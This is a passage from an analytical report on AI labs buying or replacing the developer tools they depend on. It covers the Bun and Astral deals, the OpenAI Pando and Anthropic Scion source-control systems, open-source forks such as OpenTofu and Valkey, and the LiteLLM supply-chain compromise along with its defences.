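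OpenAI's purchase of Statsig was a sensitive case for Anthropic, whose documentation listed Statsig as the service that received Claude Code measurements such as speed and reliability. The purchase meant that a competitor would own the company receiving this data. Later versions of Claude Code took their feature settings from GrowthBook, an open-source alternative to Statsig. The timing suggests that Anthropic switched in response to the deal, though it may have had technical reasons.

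Anthropic's dependence on uv is less urgent. Anthropic has recommended uv to programmers who build Python connections between Claude and other software, and Claude Code will run uv in any project that uses it. Willison said one bad outcome would be OpenAI using uv as leverage against Anthropic. OpenAI could do this by fixing Codex users' problems first or designing new features around Codex. Making uv worse for everyone would make little sense, because programmers may use both Codex and Claude Code on the same project. If OpenAI made uv treat the two agents differently, programmers could see this in the published code.

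In January 2026, two months before the Astral announcement, the Python Software Foundation said Anthropic would give it $1.5 million over two years, largely for security. The foundation runs the registry from which uv downloads packages, so the donation strengthens a part of the Python system that OpenAI won't own. It probably cost Anthropic far less than buying a company would have.

Python developers mostly seemed willing to wait. In *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, a discussion on Python's official forum, one participant thought the tools were fine to use for now. The participant argued that Astral was paying for much more development than volunteers could provide, so its version would stay ahead of any fork, at least while the team remained mostly intact.

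The largest labs have had little need to respond to the Bun deal because Codex's command-line program is written in Rust and Google's Gemini CLI runs on Node.js. Independent toolmakers that build on Bun, such as Factory, are more exposed. If Factory finds a bug that affects only its agent, it must now ask a competitor's employees to fix it or fix it itself.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face will be a larger test than any of these. Nusca (2026), in *Nvidia buys Hugging Face, OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Astra*, reported the $12.9 billion deal in September. Hugging Face runs the main site where companies and researchers share models and data, and its investors included AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon, all of which make chips that compete with Nvidia's. Public models are easy to copy to another site, but private ones are harder to move and more revealing, so if companies follow Google's example with Scale,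 they should move the private ones first.

### Strategy, hiring and price

Some of the evidence suggests that AI companies made these deals for strategic reasons, possibly including control of tools their rivals depend on. Anthropic bought a component that its main product could not easily do without, after the seller had spoken to Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI bought or agreed to buy companies at several stages of the same workflow. Ardan Labs argues that such purchases give AI companies a stronger position in programmers' workflows, beyond the value of each product.

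But a lab may also prefer to buy companies it already knows. After months of working with Bun's engineers, Anthropic knew how good they were and how well they worked together, which it would have learned much less about from interviewing strangers. Speed also matters when a product's users triple in under three months. Buying a small team that has already solved a problem can save a lab a year of hiring and building, whatever its rivals do.

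Willison notes that OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw, without buying the project, which it arranged to move to a foundation. Its agreement to buy all of Astral might therefore suggest that it wanted the tools as well as the people. But the agreement may instead reflect the interests of Astral's investors, who included Accel and Andreessen Horowitz. Hiring away the staff would have left them with shares in a company that had no employees, while a purchase pays them and avoids a dispute.

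Small purchases are also common. Law360 (2026) cites PitchBook data showing that 1,518 AI deals closed in 2025, of which 1,460 were worth less than $300 million each. Those smaller deals totaled $9.3 billion, an average of about $6.4 million each, while the remaining 58 averaged about $2.5 billion. Law360 describes the typical buyer as looking for a particular capability and the team behind it. By this standard, the Bun, Astral and Pierre purchases may be ordinary deals with well-known buyers, but their prices are undisclosed, so they may not have been cheap.

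Low prices don't explain the larger acquisitions. OpenAI agreed to pay $1.1 billion in stock for Statsig, and SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor (Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*). Cursor brought SpaceX a large business and many users, whereas Bun brought Anthropic no revenue.

The motives probably differ from deal to deal. OpenAI closed Neptune's service to outsiders, which suggests that it wanted the team and an internal tool rather than a business with customers. Anthropic kept Bun free for competitors, which is consistent with wanting a popular and well-tested runtime. It would gain little by denying them Bun later, since its biggest rivals don't use it. OpenAI's conduct after closing the Astral and Pierre deals will be better evidence of its motives than its announcements.

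Boston Consulting Group, a consultancy that advises companies on mergers, concluded in September 2026 that AI had not yet consolidated. Ardan Labs reports that the consultancy examined 41,149 majority acquisitions of technology companies since 2020, 11,372 of them linked to AI. Thousands of these deals involve little-known companies, but headlines concentrate on a handful of labs, which can give the impression that a few buyers are absorbing the industry.

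The finding is less useful for judging dependence on suppliers. Consolidation usually means that competitors merge until few remain, but a lab that buys a toolmaker doesn't reduce the number of labs and may not reduce the number of toolmakers. After Anthropic bought Bun, programmers could still choose between Bun, Node.js and other runtimes, so the number of competitors hadn't changed. But one of Factory's and OpenCode's suppliers now belonged to a competitor.

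## Building a replacement in-house: source-code hosting

OpenAI and Anthropic bought the makers of tools they could already use for free, but in 2026 each lab built a new system to store its own source code. Both said the main reason was that coding agents were producing changes faster than the old systems could handle.

### Git and the code host

Linus Torvalds wrote Git to replace BitKeeper, which Linux developers had been using to track changes to their code. In Git, a programmer saves a set of changes as a commit, which points to the commit before it. A branch is a name for the latest commit in one line of work, and the trunk is the branch that everyone shares. Programmers push commits to a server, fetch other people's commits from it, and merge finished branches into the trunk.

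Git stores every version of a file, every folder listing and every commit as a separate object that never changes. If someone edits one file in a project of 10,000 files, Git adds an object for that file, new listings for the folders that contain it and a commit, and reuses everything else. It bundles objects into packfiles, or packs, for storage and sending over a network.

A full copy of a Git repository contains the whole history, so a laptop's copy is as good as a server's. *Git at any scale* (Martí, 2026), an article for Cursor, points out that most companies still rely on a central host. Running a host is hard because the server must read each commit to learn which one came before it. If the objects sat in a remote database and each request took a millisecond, reading 10,000 in sequence would take ten seconds. According to Martí, an engineer at Google once tried spreading Git's objects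 across many machines this way, but dropped the design because copying a whole repository became too slow.

Many companies keep most of their code in a monorepo, one repository shared by many services and libraries (Mishra, 2026, *Reducing our monorepo size to improve developer velocity*). This lets a programmer change a library and every program that uses it in one step, but it also sends all the company's source-code traffic to one repository.

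### Why agents overload systems designed for people

An engineer who once worked on one change at a time can now have agents prepare several at once. Each push starts several automated tests, and each test fetches the code again. At ten tests per push, an engineer who goes from one push a day to five causes 50 fetches a day instead of ten.

Fetches take a lot of work because the server normally prepares a separate pack for each client. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, explains that the client and server first work out which objects the client lacks. The server then has to find those objects and decompress and recompress some of them. Enough simultaneous fetches can exhaust the server's processor and disk capacity.

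A large host keeps several copies of a repository, and the copies have to agree on where each branch points after a push. Many systems ensure this by putting all updates to a repository in one order, so a push to one branch has to wait for pushes to unrelated branches.

Queueing theory shows why such a system can fail suddenly. Let *t* be the average time an update takes and λ the number of pushes per second. If pushes arrive at random and vary in length, the average time from arrival to completion is

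*W* = *t*/(1 − λ*t*)

Suppose an update takes half a second. At one push per second, the average push finishes in one second. At 1.8 per second it takes five seconds, so 80% more traffic makes the delay five times as long. At two per second the queue grows without limit.

Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Source Control*, cites figures of 1.4 billion commits on GitHub in April 2026, 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September. GitHub's Celenza (2026), in *Building Git infrastructure for agent-scale development*, warns that this growth can strain systems that all repositories share. A company that uses no agents may therefore get slower service because other customers use them.

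GitHub had an outage of 7 hours and 47 minutes on August 17, according to the QbitAI article *GitHub不堪重负！OpenAI收购替代品，A社原地自研，马斯克也要搞* (听雨, 2026). QbitAI is a Chinese technology outlet. For a customer affected throughout, that outage alone would reduce availability for the year to about 99.91%. GitHub's status page recorded two more incidents on November 3, one of which affected Git operations. The next day, some requests to review or merge code failed.

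The same outage does more damage to a company with many agents. Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 on its busiest day in September. An outage as long as August's would hold up about 800 changes at the May rate and about 9,700 at September's peak rate.

### What Pando replaced

OpenAI (2026) described its new system, Pando, on November 2. *OpenAI Pando* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean, reports that the system serving OpenAI's monorepo began to fall behind in late 2025. Pushes and fetches slowed, merges failed, and reliability dropped below 90% at one point.

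It isn't clear whether GitHub ran that older system. The best evidence that it did is a March 2026 report by The Information, which 听雨 recounts. According to the report, OpenAI's engineers had repeatedly run into GitHub outages, and the company was developing an internal alternative. The timing fits Pando, which went from design to live use in ten weeks and began handling real traffic in April, so work on it must have started in late January or February.

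GitHub's outages probably contributed to the decision, but OpenAI attributes it to the load on its monorepo. That load would have strained any host that puts all of a repository's updates in one order, even one that rarely went down. Nothing suggests that GitHub treated OpenAI worse because Microsoft sells a competing agent. The outages affected GitHub's customers generally, and GitHub had good reason to prevent them.

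### How Pando works

OpenAI first modelled two common ways of running Git on many machines. In a three-phase commit, a coordinator checks that every copy of the repository can accept an update, has the copies prepare for it, and then has them apply it. With a write-ahead log, the system writes each update to a shared log, and the copies apply the updates in the order they were logged. OpenNET's *Компания OpenAI представила Pando, высокопроизводительный бэкенд для Git* (2026) reports that neither method could handle the growth in simultaneous pushes and fetches at OpenAI.

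Pando orders updates separately for each branch. When an agent pushes, Pando saves the pack as a permanent file in shared storage and records the branch's new position in a separate database. Two pushes compete only if they try to update the same branch, so a hundred agents on a hundred branches don't have to wait for one another.

In exchange, OpenAI gave up a consistent view of the whole repository at a single moment. If one agent updates branch A at 10:00:01 and another updates branch B at 10:00:02, a program that reads both might see the new B with the old A, a combination that never existed. This rarely matters to an agent working on one branch, but a tool that compares many branches has to allow for it. Pando still provides causal consistency, which generally means that nobody sees an update without the earlier updates it depends on.

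Pando also passes on the packs it received in pushes instead of preparing a new pack for every fetch. This is difficult because a pushed pack leaves out objects the server already has. A Git server normally sends the client a list of all its branches, so the client may leave out objects that the server has only on an obscure branch. The pack would then be useless to anyone without that branch.

When a client pushes a new branch, Pando therefore sends it information only about the trunk. Nearly every engineer and agent has the trunk, so they can use the resulting pack. Nesbitt reports that the median pack made this way was under 20 kibibytes.

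When a client fetches, Pando replies with an empty pack and a list of links to the stored packs the client needs. The client downloads them from a nearby cache, which already has the requested pack more than 99% of the time. Since thousands of tiny packs would be slow to search and download, Pando gradually combines them into larger ones in the background.

OpenAI says the median delay for a push fell by nearly 80%. The median doesn't show how long the slowest pushes take, and those may annoy engineers most, although OpenAI says merges have also become more reliable. Pando sends nearly a petabyte of data a day, an average of about 42 terabytes an hour, and sent more than 57 terabytes in its busiest hour.

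### Anthropic's Scion

Anthropic (2026) reported in October that it had replaced Git with an in-house system called Scion for its monorepo, and gave the growth in merges as the reason. The September figure of 30,401 merges a day slightly overstates that growth. The chart that Willison (2026) annotated in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* shows that this was the peak, reached on September 9. Earlier that month, merges had been running at about 17,000 a day, which is still nearly seven times the May average.

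The repository is also unusually large. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Willison, a compressed working copy is over 25 gigabytes, and automated tests make about 25 million checkouts a day. Sending a full copy each time would mean transferring about 625 petabytes a day, hundreds of times what Pando sends. Anthropic ran several hundred mirrors, or extra copies of the repository, to spread the load, but they became harder to keep up to date as the trunk changed faster.

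Most of the programs fetching code were agents and automated jobs with a permanent connection. Many needed only a small part of the repository, such as the changed lines in one file. Scion therefore sends each file only when a client needs it, and the server searches the history, creates commits and merges changes.

Scion's users cannot work independently of the server, which InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026) identifies as a drawback. Willison compares Scion to Subversion, an older centralised system that many programmers left for Git. Being unable to work offline matters less for an agent in a data centre than for a programmer on a train, and an agent that calls a remote model needs a connection anyway.

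Even with faster storage, the code still has to be checked. At 30,000 merges a day, more than 600 other changes would land during a half-hour test, so a change that passes may no longer work with the current trunk. Anthropic found that locking the whole repository to merge changes one at a time didn't work well at this scale. It now puts more effort into testing code after it merges and before the software goes into use. The company says Claude usually repairs conflicts faster than people would find them, but 听雨 notes that it gave no figures.

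A Databricks source-control engineer, writing as typesanitizer, was less impressed in *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke*. As Nesbitt summarises the argument, much of Scion's design already existed in Meta's Mononoke, Google's Piper and the commercial product Perforce. Databricks also serves its tests from fewer than ten mirrors, but its trunk has 20 to 50 gigabytes of history, against almost 100 at Anthropic, and it may have far fewer checkouts, so the two companies aren't directly comparable.

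The criticism still matters to the choice between building and buying, because Anthropic appears to have had more than two options. It could have looked for a cheaper way to run its mirrors, bought Perforce, or adapted Mononoke, whose code Meta publishes. Any of these would have needed work to fit Anthropic's agents and permissions. Since such systems already existed, Anthropic seems to have built Scion for a closer fit and faster delivery.

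### Cursor's Origin and GitHub's redesign

Cursor opened early testing of its own code host, Origin, on August 17, three days after SpaceX completed its purchase of the company. Customers can store a new project there and review and merge changes without using GitHub. They can also keep the main copy of an existing project on GitHub and a synchronised copy in Cursor. Comments made in Cursor also appear on GitHub.

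Martí's article explained the design behind Cursor's hosting well enough for Tobi Lutke, the head of Shopify, to write an open-source version over a weekend. His program records updates in a write-ahead log on ordinary cloud storage and needs no separate database. OpenAI decided against a log for its monorepo, but the method may suit Cursor better, because a host with many separate projects has only a short queue of updates for each. Some hosts serve millions of projects. In August, the app-building start-up Lovable was creating more than eight million repositories a week, with peaks of 250 a second.

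According to 听雨, agents working on different branches of a GitHub repository could previously delay one another when they wrote to it. GitHub is now making those updates run in parallel, much as OpenAI did. It is also separating the capacity for reading code from the capacity for writing it, so that a rush of tests does not slow pushes. *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, November 5, 2026) describes the aim as letting thousands of agents push to one repository at once. GitHub has also added four million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage this year.

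| System | Users | Works with Git programs | Main change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pando | OpenAI | Yes | Separate order for each branch; reused packs | No view of all branches at one moment |
| Scion | Anthropic | No | Server does most of the work | No offline work; harder to replace |
| Origin | Cursor's customers | Yes | Hosting and review inside Cursor | Review records can build up in Cursor |
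| GitHub's redesign | GitHub's customers | Yes | Parallel updates; separate capacity for reading | Arrives in stages |

OpenAI was using Pando about six months before GitHub published the details of its redesign. Because OpenAI's traffic was growing so fast, those months may have justified building Pando even if GitHub's new system turns out to be just as good.

### Keeping the option to leave

OpenAI kept the Git protocol, the rules Git programs use to exchange data, so it could replace the server without changing how its engineers and agents work. InfoQ's *OpenAI Scales Git for Coding Agents with Pando* (2026) also stresses this continuity. OpenAI could leave Pando the same way, by copying the repository and its history to another Git host and pointing its programs to the new address. The main obstacle would be finding a host that could handle the traffic.

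Some of Pando's speed depends on changes to the Git client. OpenAI has published these changes and is offering them to the Git project, so other hosts may eventually use the same methods. OpenNET reports that Pando's server code is still private, but that OpenAI may publish it or give outsiders access to the technology.

Leaving Scion would be harder. Anthropic would have to convert its history back to Git and rewrite the tools and automated jobs that depend on Scion's server. Agents have seen a lot of Git in their training data but presumably need instructions to use Scion. No supplier can exploit this switching cost, because Anthropic owns the system. But if GitHub later offered something better, Anthropic might keep paying to maintain Scion because moving would take too much work.

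Anthropic could drop Git because it controls the software on both sides of the connection. Martí notes that a company hosting other people's code cannot change the Git programs those people use without annoying them. Anthropic has accepted the same limit for people outside the company and still keeps public projects, including Claude Code's public repository, on GitHub.

The Git protocol does not transfer review comments or permissions, so these remain hard to move. Cursor's Origin synchronises comments with GitHub, so customers can easily try it without leaving GitHub and can go back just as easily. A customer that starts a project in Origin has no copy of its comments on GitHub, so leaving gets harder with every review.

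### Whether AI makes building cheaper than buying

The labs built these systems quickly. One OpenAI engineer designed Pando, and a team of agents carried out the design, writing and testing most of the code. Pando was handling live traffic ten weeks after work began. OpenNET reports that the project used formal verification, which checks mathematically that a design or program has certain properties. At Anthropic, seven engineers working with Claude spent five months, or about three engineer-years in total, building Scion and a code-review tool and moving the whole monorepo.

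In 2026, Bun's developers rewrote the runtime from Zig, a young programming language, to Rust, which many more companies use. Their project gives one estimate of what this kind of work costs. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, probably less than employing one experienced engineer for a year. Anthropic owns both Bun and Claude, so it paid for computing capacity rather than the list price. The $165,000 excludes the time of the people who directed and checked the work.

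All three projects suited AI well. The old version of Bun showed what the new one should do, and a host that uses Git's protocol has precise rules to follow. An agent can test its work against the old version or the rules thousands of times. Scion had fewer fixed rules, but Anthropic could compare it with the Git repository it was replacing. AI would save less on a product whose buyers disagree about what it should do.

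OpenAI also had scarce and valuable expertise. Taylor Blau, who co-wrote its account, had spent years working on Git at GitHub. Agents can write the code for a design like Pando's, but somebody first had to realise that OpenAI didn't need to put all updates in a single order. A company without such a person might get a system that works in tests but loses data under load. Companies publicise their successes more readily than the projects they abandon, so the published schedules are probably better than average.

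Maintenance can easily cost more than construction. Suppose an engineer costs $500,000 a year. A project like Scion, at 35 engineer-months, would cost about $1.46 million in labour. Having two engineers maintain it for the next three years would cost about $2.49 million in present value at a 10% discount rate. If AI halved only the construction cost, the total would fall from $3.95 million to $3.22 million, or by 18%, compared with almost a third if it halved only the maintenance cost.

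Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, expects AI to greatly reduce maintenance work. In an interview summarised by 龙 in *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*, he said a model can go through a whole codebase in hours and update the outside software it uses, a job people tend to postpone. He has an interest in selling Codex, but this is a plausible use of agents, since tests usually show whether an update broke something. It is less clear that agents can take over the night and weekend work of fixing a code host that has failed for a new reason while every engineer waits.

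Growth raises the cost of maintaining an in-house host. Anthropic says that every bottleneck it removes immediately leads to more code. If merges kept growing twelvefold every four months, a system with ten times the capacity it needed would be full in less than four months. GitHub faces the same growth but can spread the cost of each redesign over all its customers, while a lab that builds its own host has to pay the full cost itself. Building is therefore easier to justify for a company whose needs are very different from what other customers want to pay for.

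Building a replacement with coding agents also creates a dependence on the model that wrote the code. If agents wrote most of a system, perhaps nobody on the staff knows it well enough to repair it quickly without them. OpenAI and Anthropic use their own models for this work, so neither needs a rival's permission. Another company that replaces GitHub with a system written by Claude or Codex comes to depend on Anthropic or OpenAI instead.

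For most companies, depending on the model would be safer than depending on a code host. When a code host fails, work stops at once, but software keeps running if the model used to write it becomes unavailable. Another lab's model can read the code and take over, although it may need time to learn the system. The danger is greatest when both fail at the same time. If the company's code host had broken during the 19 days in June 2026 when Fable 5 was unavailable, its engineers would have had to repair it with an older model, a rival's model or their own knowledge of the code.

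## What an open-source licence protects

If a tool is open source, a company that worries about the tool's owner can keep a copy of the code and has permission to go on using it. The company may then not have to buy the supplier or build a replacement. Perforce, which sells support for open-source software, found in a 2026 survey that 55% of respondents chose such software partly to avoid vendor lock-in.

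### What an owner can change

A software licence is the copyright holder's permission to use code on stated terms, and permissive licences such as MIT and BSD set very few. *Community Erosion Post License Change* (Visser, 2025) explains that the BSD licence lets anyone use the code for any purpose, modify it without publishing the changes, build it into a proprietary product and redistribute it. The main condition is to keep the copyright notice. Copyleft licences set more conditions. One of them, the AGPL, requires a company that offers a modified program as an online service to give its users the modified source code.

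The permission comes with each released copy and gives nobody a right to future versions, so a new owner can publish the next version on different terms. But the MIT licence has no end date and no clause for withdrawing it from people who follow its terms. If Anthropic closed Bun's code, Factory and OpenCode could keep using and changing the last open version indefinitely. They would have to write their own fixes, including security fixes, because they could not copy them from the closed version.

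To close later versions, the owner also needs rights over code that outsiders contributed. Foster notes in *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) that some projects secure these rights by having contributors sign over their copyright. The permissive licence terms that protect users of old versions also make later versions easier to close. They already let anyone, including the owner, put contributed code in a proprietary product, so this transfer is largely unnecessary.

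A promise about future versions gives less protection than a licence. The company behind the widely used Redis database wrote in 2018 that the project would always keep its BSD licence, but dropped it in 2024. Anthropic's promise to keep Bun open source appears sincere, but it is also a promise about future versions.

### Is a fork the worst case?

Armin Ronacher wrote Rye, a Python tool that Astral took over and effectively merged into uv. In August 2024 he argued that even in the worst possible future, uv was "a very forkable and maintainable thing". He thought that even if Astral shut down or abused its control of the licence, Python programmers would be better off than before uv existed. Astral's Douglas Creager made a similar argument on the day OpenAI announced it was buying the company. According to Willison, Creager said permissive licences meant that the worst case was "fork and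 move on" rather than the software disappearing.

The licence gives others the legal right to fork uv, but a fork would protect users in practice only if somebody competent maintained it year after year. Ronacher had read uv's code and built a similar tool, so his opinion that others could maintain it carries weight, but it leaves open who would pay them.

Suppose a fork of uv needs five engineers at $500,000 a year each, or $2.5 million a year. A company that would lose $3 million a year if uv decayed has reason to pay for the whole fork. If four companies would each lose $1 million a year, the fork is worth $4 million a year to the group, but none will fund it alone and each would prefer to let the others pay. They need a way to share the cost, which is one reason forks often start inside a foundation.

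### OpenTofu and Valkey

Two recent forks began after owners changed their software's licences. HashiCorp's Terraform lets engineers describe in text files the servers and networks they want, then sets them up with a cloud provider. HashiCorp replaced Terraform's open-source licence with one that restricts commercial use by competitors. Users published a manifesto asking it to reconsider, then created OpenTofu. Redis keeps data in memory so that programs can read it quickly. Its owner adopted terms that stopped cloud providers from selling Redis as a service without an agreement, and contributors responded by creating Valkey. Both owners complained that other companies were profiting from work the owners had paid for.

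| | OpenTofu | Valkey |
|---|---|---|
| Licence change | August 10, 2023 | March 20, 2024 |
| Fork | 15 days later | 8 days later |
| Regular contributors | 31 in the first year | 29 in the first six months |
| Of these, previously worked on the original | None | 18 |
| Employer with most contributors | Spacelift | Amazon |
| First stable release | January 2024 | April 2024 |

OpenTofu's backers committed at least 18 full-time developers for at least five years, according to the Linux Foundation (2023), the non-profit that took in both forks. But Foster found that three companies wrote most of the lines added in the first year, with Spacelift's employees contributing 55% and those of Env0 and Scalr another 24%. All three sell services for managing Terraform, so the new licence threatened their business.

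About half a year after the fork, LeanerCloud News' *Current OpenTofu contributors vs. pledged FTEs* counted about five active contributors, far fewer than the 18 full-time equivalents pledged. The count came from GitHub's graphs, which can miss people who plan, review or answer questions. HashiCorp kept investing in Terraform. By Foster's figures, its regular contributors made 1,620 commits to Terraform in the year after the licence change, three times as many as OpenTofu's regular contributors made in that project's first year.

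Even so, people who had never contributed to Terraform turned its code into a stable product in about four months, according to Datanami's *OpenTofu Announces General Availability* (2024). This is good evidence for Ronacher's view that a capable team can take over someone else's code.

Valkey, a fork of Redis, had an easier start. In the year before Redis changed its licence, regular contributors from other companies made 54% of the commits, although Redis's own employees wrote most of the new lines. Many of those outside contributors moved to Valkey while staying with the same employers. Lorusso (2025) recounts in *Forking Ahead* that the founding group came from Amazon's cloud division, Ericsson, Oracle and Google. No outside contributor made five or more commits to Redis in the six months after the licence change.

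A fork of uv would probably begin more like OpenTofu than Valkey, because Astral's paid staff have done so much of the development. The new maintainers would have to learn the code first, unless some of those staff left OpenAI to join the fork.

Both forks are still active, though Valkey seems to have replaced its original more widely. AWS's *Valkey turns two* reports more than 100 million downloads of the packaged program and describes Valkey as the default of its kind at nearly every major cloud provider. But Amazon is Valkey's largest backer, and the download count can include repeated downloads by automated systems. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) is a more independent source. Forks typically decline soon after they begin, but it reports that Valkey received slightly more commits than Redis in all but two months of the previous year. Amazon and Google are RedMonk customers, and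 RedMonk warns that commits don't measure use.

OpenTofu had passed 10 million downloads from GitHub by March 2026, according to CNCF (2026), the cloud-software foundation that hosts it. It was still in the foundation's "sandbox", the entry level for young projects. TurboGeek's *OpenTofu vs Terraform in 2026* lists Boeing, Capital One and AMD among OpenTofu's users and says that many teams run both programs while they migrate. An earlier TechTarget article, published while IBM's purchase of HashiCorp was pending, quoted the analyst Andi Mann, who saw decent adoption at smaller technology companies but no "tsunami" of large businesses leaving Terraform.

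A fork can also help people who never switch to it. Redis added the AGPL as an option in May 2025, which made new versions open source again, though on stricter terms than before. Visser leaves open whether Valkey's success caused this. Elastic, which had closed its search engine Elasticsearch in 2021, did the same in 2024, after Amazon had maintained a fork for more than three years. Foster also cites a RedMonk analysis that found no evidence that dropping an open-source licence improved vendors' financial results. An owner that expects a strong fork and little extra revenue has a good reason to keep its open-source licence.

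### When nobody takes over

OpenTofu and Valkey are among the successful forks, but a legal right to fork doesn't mean that someone will. Foster counted about 18 projects that vendors had moved to closed licences since 2018 and found only five sustained forks, all of which followed licence changes by Elastic, HashiCorp or Redis. The other projects' users didn't necessarily suffer, because some may have had good alternatives or found the new terms acceptable.

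The closest precedent for an AI lab forking a tool it depends on is OpenSearch, Amazon's fork of Elasticsearch. Amazon sold Elasticsearch as a cloud service, so it had enough at stake to maintain its own version. In the fork's first year, a handful of Amazon employees wrote 80% of the added lines. Anthropic or Google could afford to maintain a fork of uv in the same way. A start-up that depends on uv would have to hope that one of them maintained a fork it could use.

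Licence changes are also unusually likely to provoke a fork, because they happen on a particular day and give everyone the same grievance. If OpenAI gradually moved uv's engineers to other work, bugs would take longer to fix and support for new Python versions would come later, but users could keep postponing a fork.

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) gives a rough idea of what might follow when a project is neglected. Of the 1,932 popular GitHub projects studied, 315 had lost their core developers, and 128 of these (41%) survived because new ones took over. About a tenth of all the projects lost their core developers and were not rescued. The figures predate coding agents, which may have made it easier to learn and repair unfamiliar code.

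Those rescues did not necessarily involve forks. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) found that developers rarely used forks to continue failed projects. The median failed project had 400 forks on GitHub, but a fork can be made by pressing a button, and most attracted hardly any interest. One of the exceptions was being actively developed, mainly inside Google. This fits the cases above, in which the people who kept a fork going usually had an employer who needed it.

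### What a fork has to replace

An open-source licence gives users rights to the code but no claim on the maintainers' time, the roadmap, the trademark, the hosted services around the tool or the channel that delivers its updates.

Users of uv depend on Astral's engineers because the tool installs ready-made copies of Python that Astral builds. Work on an alternative has also depended on Astral. In *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, a discussion on Python's official forum, one developer described working since October on similar builds that python.org would publish. That work had been on hold until Astral contributed its own patches to Python.

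The owner also controls the roadmap. Anybody can write a feature for uv, but OpenAI would decide whether the official version includes it. A fork's developers can add the feature and keep copying improvements from the original, though this gets harder as the two diverge. After a licence change they have to stop copying, and they may have to defend work they wrote themselves. LeanerCloud News mentions that HashiCorp's lawyers accused OpenTofu of taking the company's intellectual property.

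Forks normally need a new name as well. OpenTofu began as OpenTF, and a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation owns Valkey's name and logo. Programmers who moved to a renamed fork of uv would have to find it, decide whether to trust it, and change the scripts and agent instructions that call uv by name.

Hosted services can be harder to replace than code. Terraform relies on plug-ins called providers, one for each outside service it manages, and downloads them from a registry that HashiCorp runs. HashiCorp changed the registry's terms so that only Terraform could use it, so OpenTofu had to build its own, as the Linux Foundation's *OpenTofu Release Candidate Is Out, GA Set for Jan 10th* explains. Editors forked from VS Code have the same problem with Microsoft's extension marketplace.

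Astral's paid package registry, pyx, is a service of this kind. A customer can copy uv's code in a minute, but the copy doesn't include pyx's servers or the private packages and access rules stored on them. If OpenAI closed pyx, the customer would have to export its packages, set up another registry and reconfigure every project that used pyx. Neptune's customers faced a similar job after OpenAI bought Neptune.

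Shared standards may protect uv's users better than its licence does. One participant in the forum discussion uses uv in almost every project but keeps nearly all the settings in formats that other Python tools also read. Someone who works this way could switch package managers without waiting for a fork. Other tools have also begun to copy uv's features. For instance, the older package manager pip can now ignore packages published after a chosen date.

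The release channel is how new versions of a package reach users. Most Python programmers install packages by name from PyPI, the Python registry. A fork starts with no users there, while new versions of the original still reach everyone who already has it installed. An attacker who takes over a popular package's release channel can reach the same people.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many labs' models through one interface. Companies can use it to avoid tying their code to a single lab. In March 2026, attackers published two versions containing malicious code.

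PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, another open-source tool, which the attackers had already compromised. That compromise exposed an access token for publishing LiteLLM. The malicious versions of LiteLLM sent the attackers passwords, keys and files from the machines that installed them. The attackers could then use stolen publishing keys to compromise more packages.

The first user reported the problem after an hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI removed the versions a little over an hour later, after they had been available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. In that time people and automated systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 260,000 over the same period, so close to half of the installations fetched whatever version was newest. The rest presumably asked for a particular older version, known as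 pinning, or had some other limit in place.

Many of those affected may never have chosen LiteLLM themselves, because other packages depend on it. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an analysis that found 2,337 such packages, 88% of which would have allowed a malicious version to be installed.

The best-known victim was Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It confirmed a breach and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. An extortion group said it had taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. Mercor didn't confirm this, and it was unclear how the group had obtained the data it published.

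The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, and that a class action covered more than 40,000 people. The labs were concerned that outsiders might have learned how they train their models. Google had feared a similar leak when Meta invested in Scale AI, but that danger came from a competitor's stake in the supplier. In the Mercor case, the danger spread from a security tool to a library, then to a data company and the labs, so a lab could have been exposed even if it had checked every package on its own machines.

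LiteLLM's licence gave users the right to fork the library, but this didn't protect them from the attack. They needed to avoid installing two particular versions during one afternoon or night. The licence didn't cause the attack either, and attackers can also compromise updates to proprietary software. Open source probably made detection faster because anyone could inspect the package, and PyPI received 13 reports from users.

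PyPI recommends two defences. A lock file records the exact version of each package and a digital fingerprint of its contents, so a later installation cannot fetch something else unnoticed. A "dependency cooldown" tells the package manager to ignore anything published within a set period. Three days would have been ample in this case. Cooldowns still work if many companies use them, because security researchers scan new packages without waiting for customers to install them. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so some update tools make an exception for those.

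These defences depend on people whose work somebody has to fund. Outside donors pay for the two security specialists who worked with LiteLLM's developers on the response. Anthropic's donation to the Python Software Foundation supports the same kind of work and helps Anthropic's competitors just as much.

### Judging upkeep after a purchase

Programmers can look for signs that Bun or uv is declining under a new owner by comparing the releases, open issues (problem reports) and outside contributions in its public repository before and after the deal. These numbers are easy to misread, as the forks of Terraform and Redis show.

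More activity on a project doesn't mean its owner is treating outsiders well. HashiCorp's regular contributors made two thirds more commits in the year after the company dropped Terraform's open-source licence than in the year before. Anthropic could likewise put more work into Bun while directing most of it at Claude Code's needs.

The number of contributors depends on who counts as one. Visser found 49 for Valkey in late 2025, but Valkey's own review of that year reports 346, because it includes people who only reported a problem or proposed a change. Counts of changed lines can be more misleading. Google appears to have written 41% of the lines added to Valkey in its first six months, but most of Google's lines came from two formatting changes.

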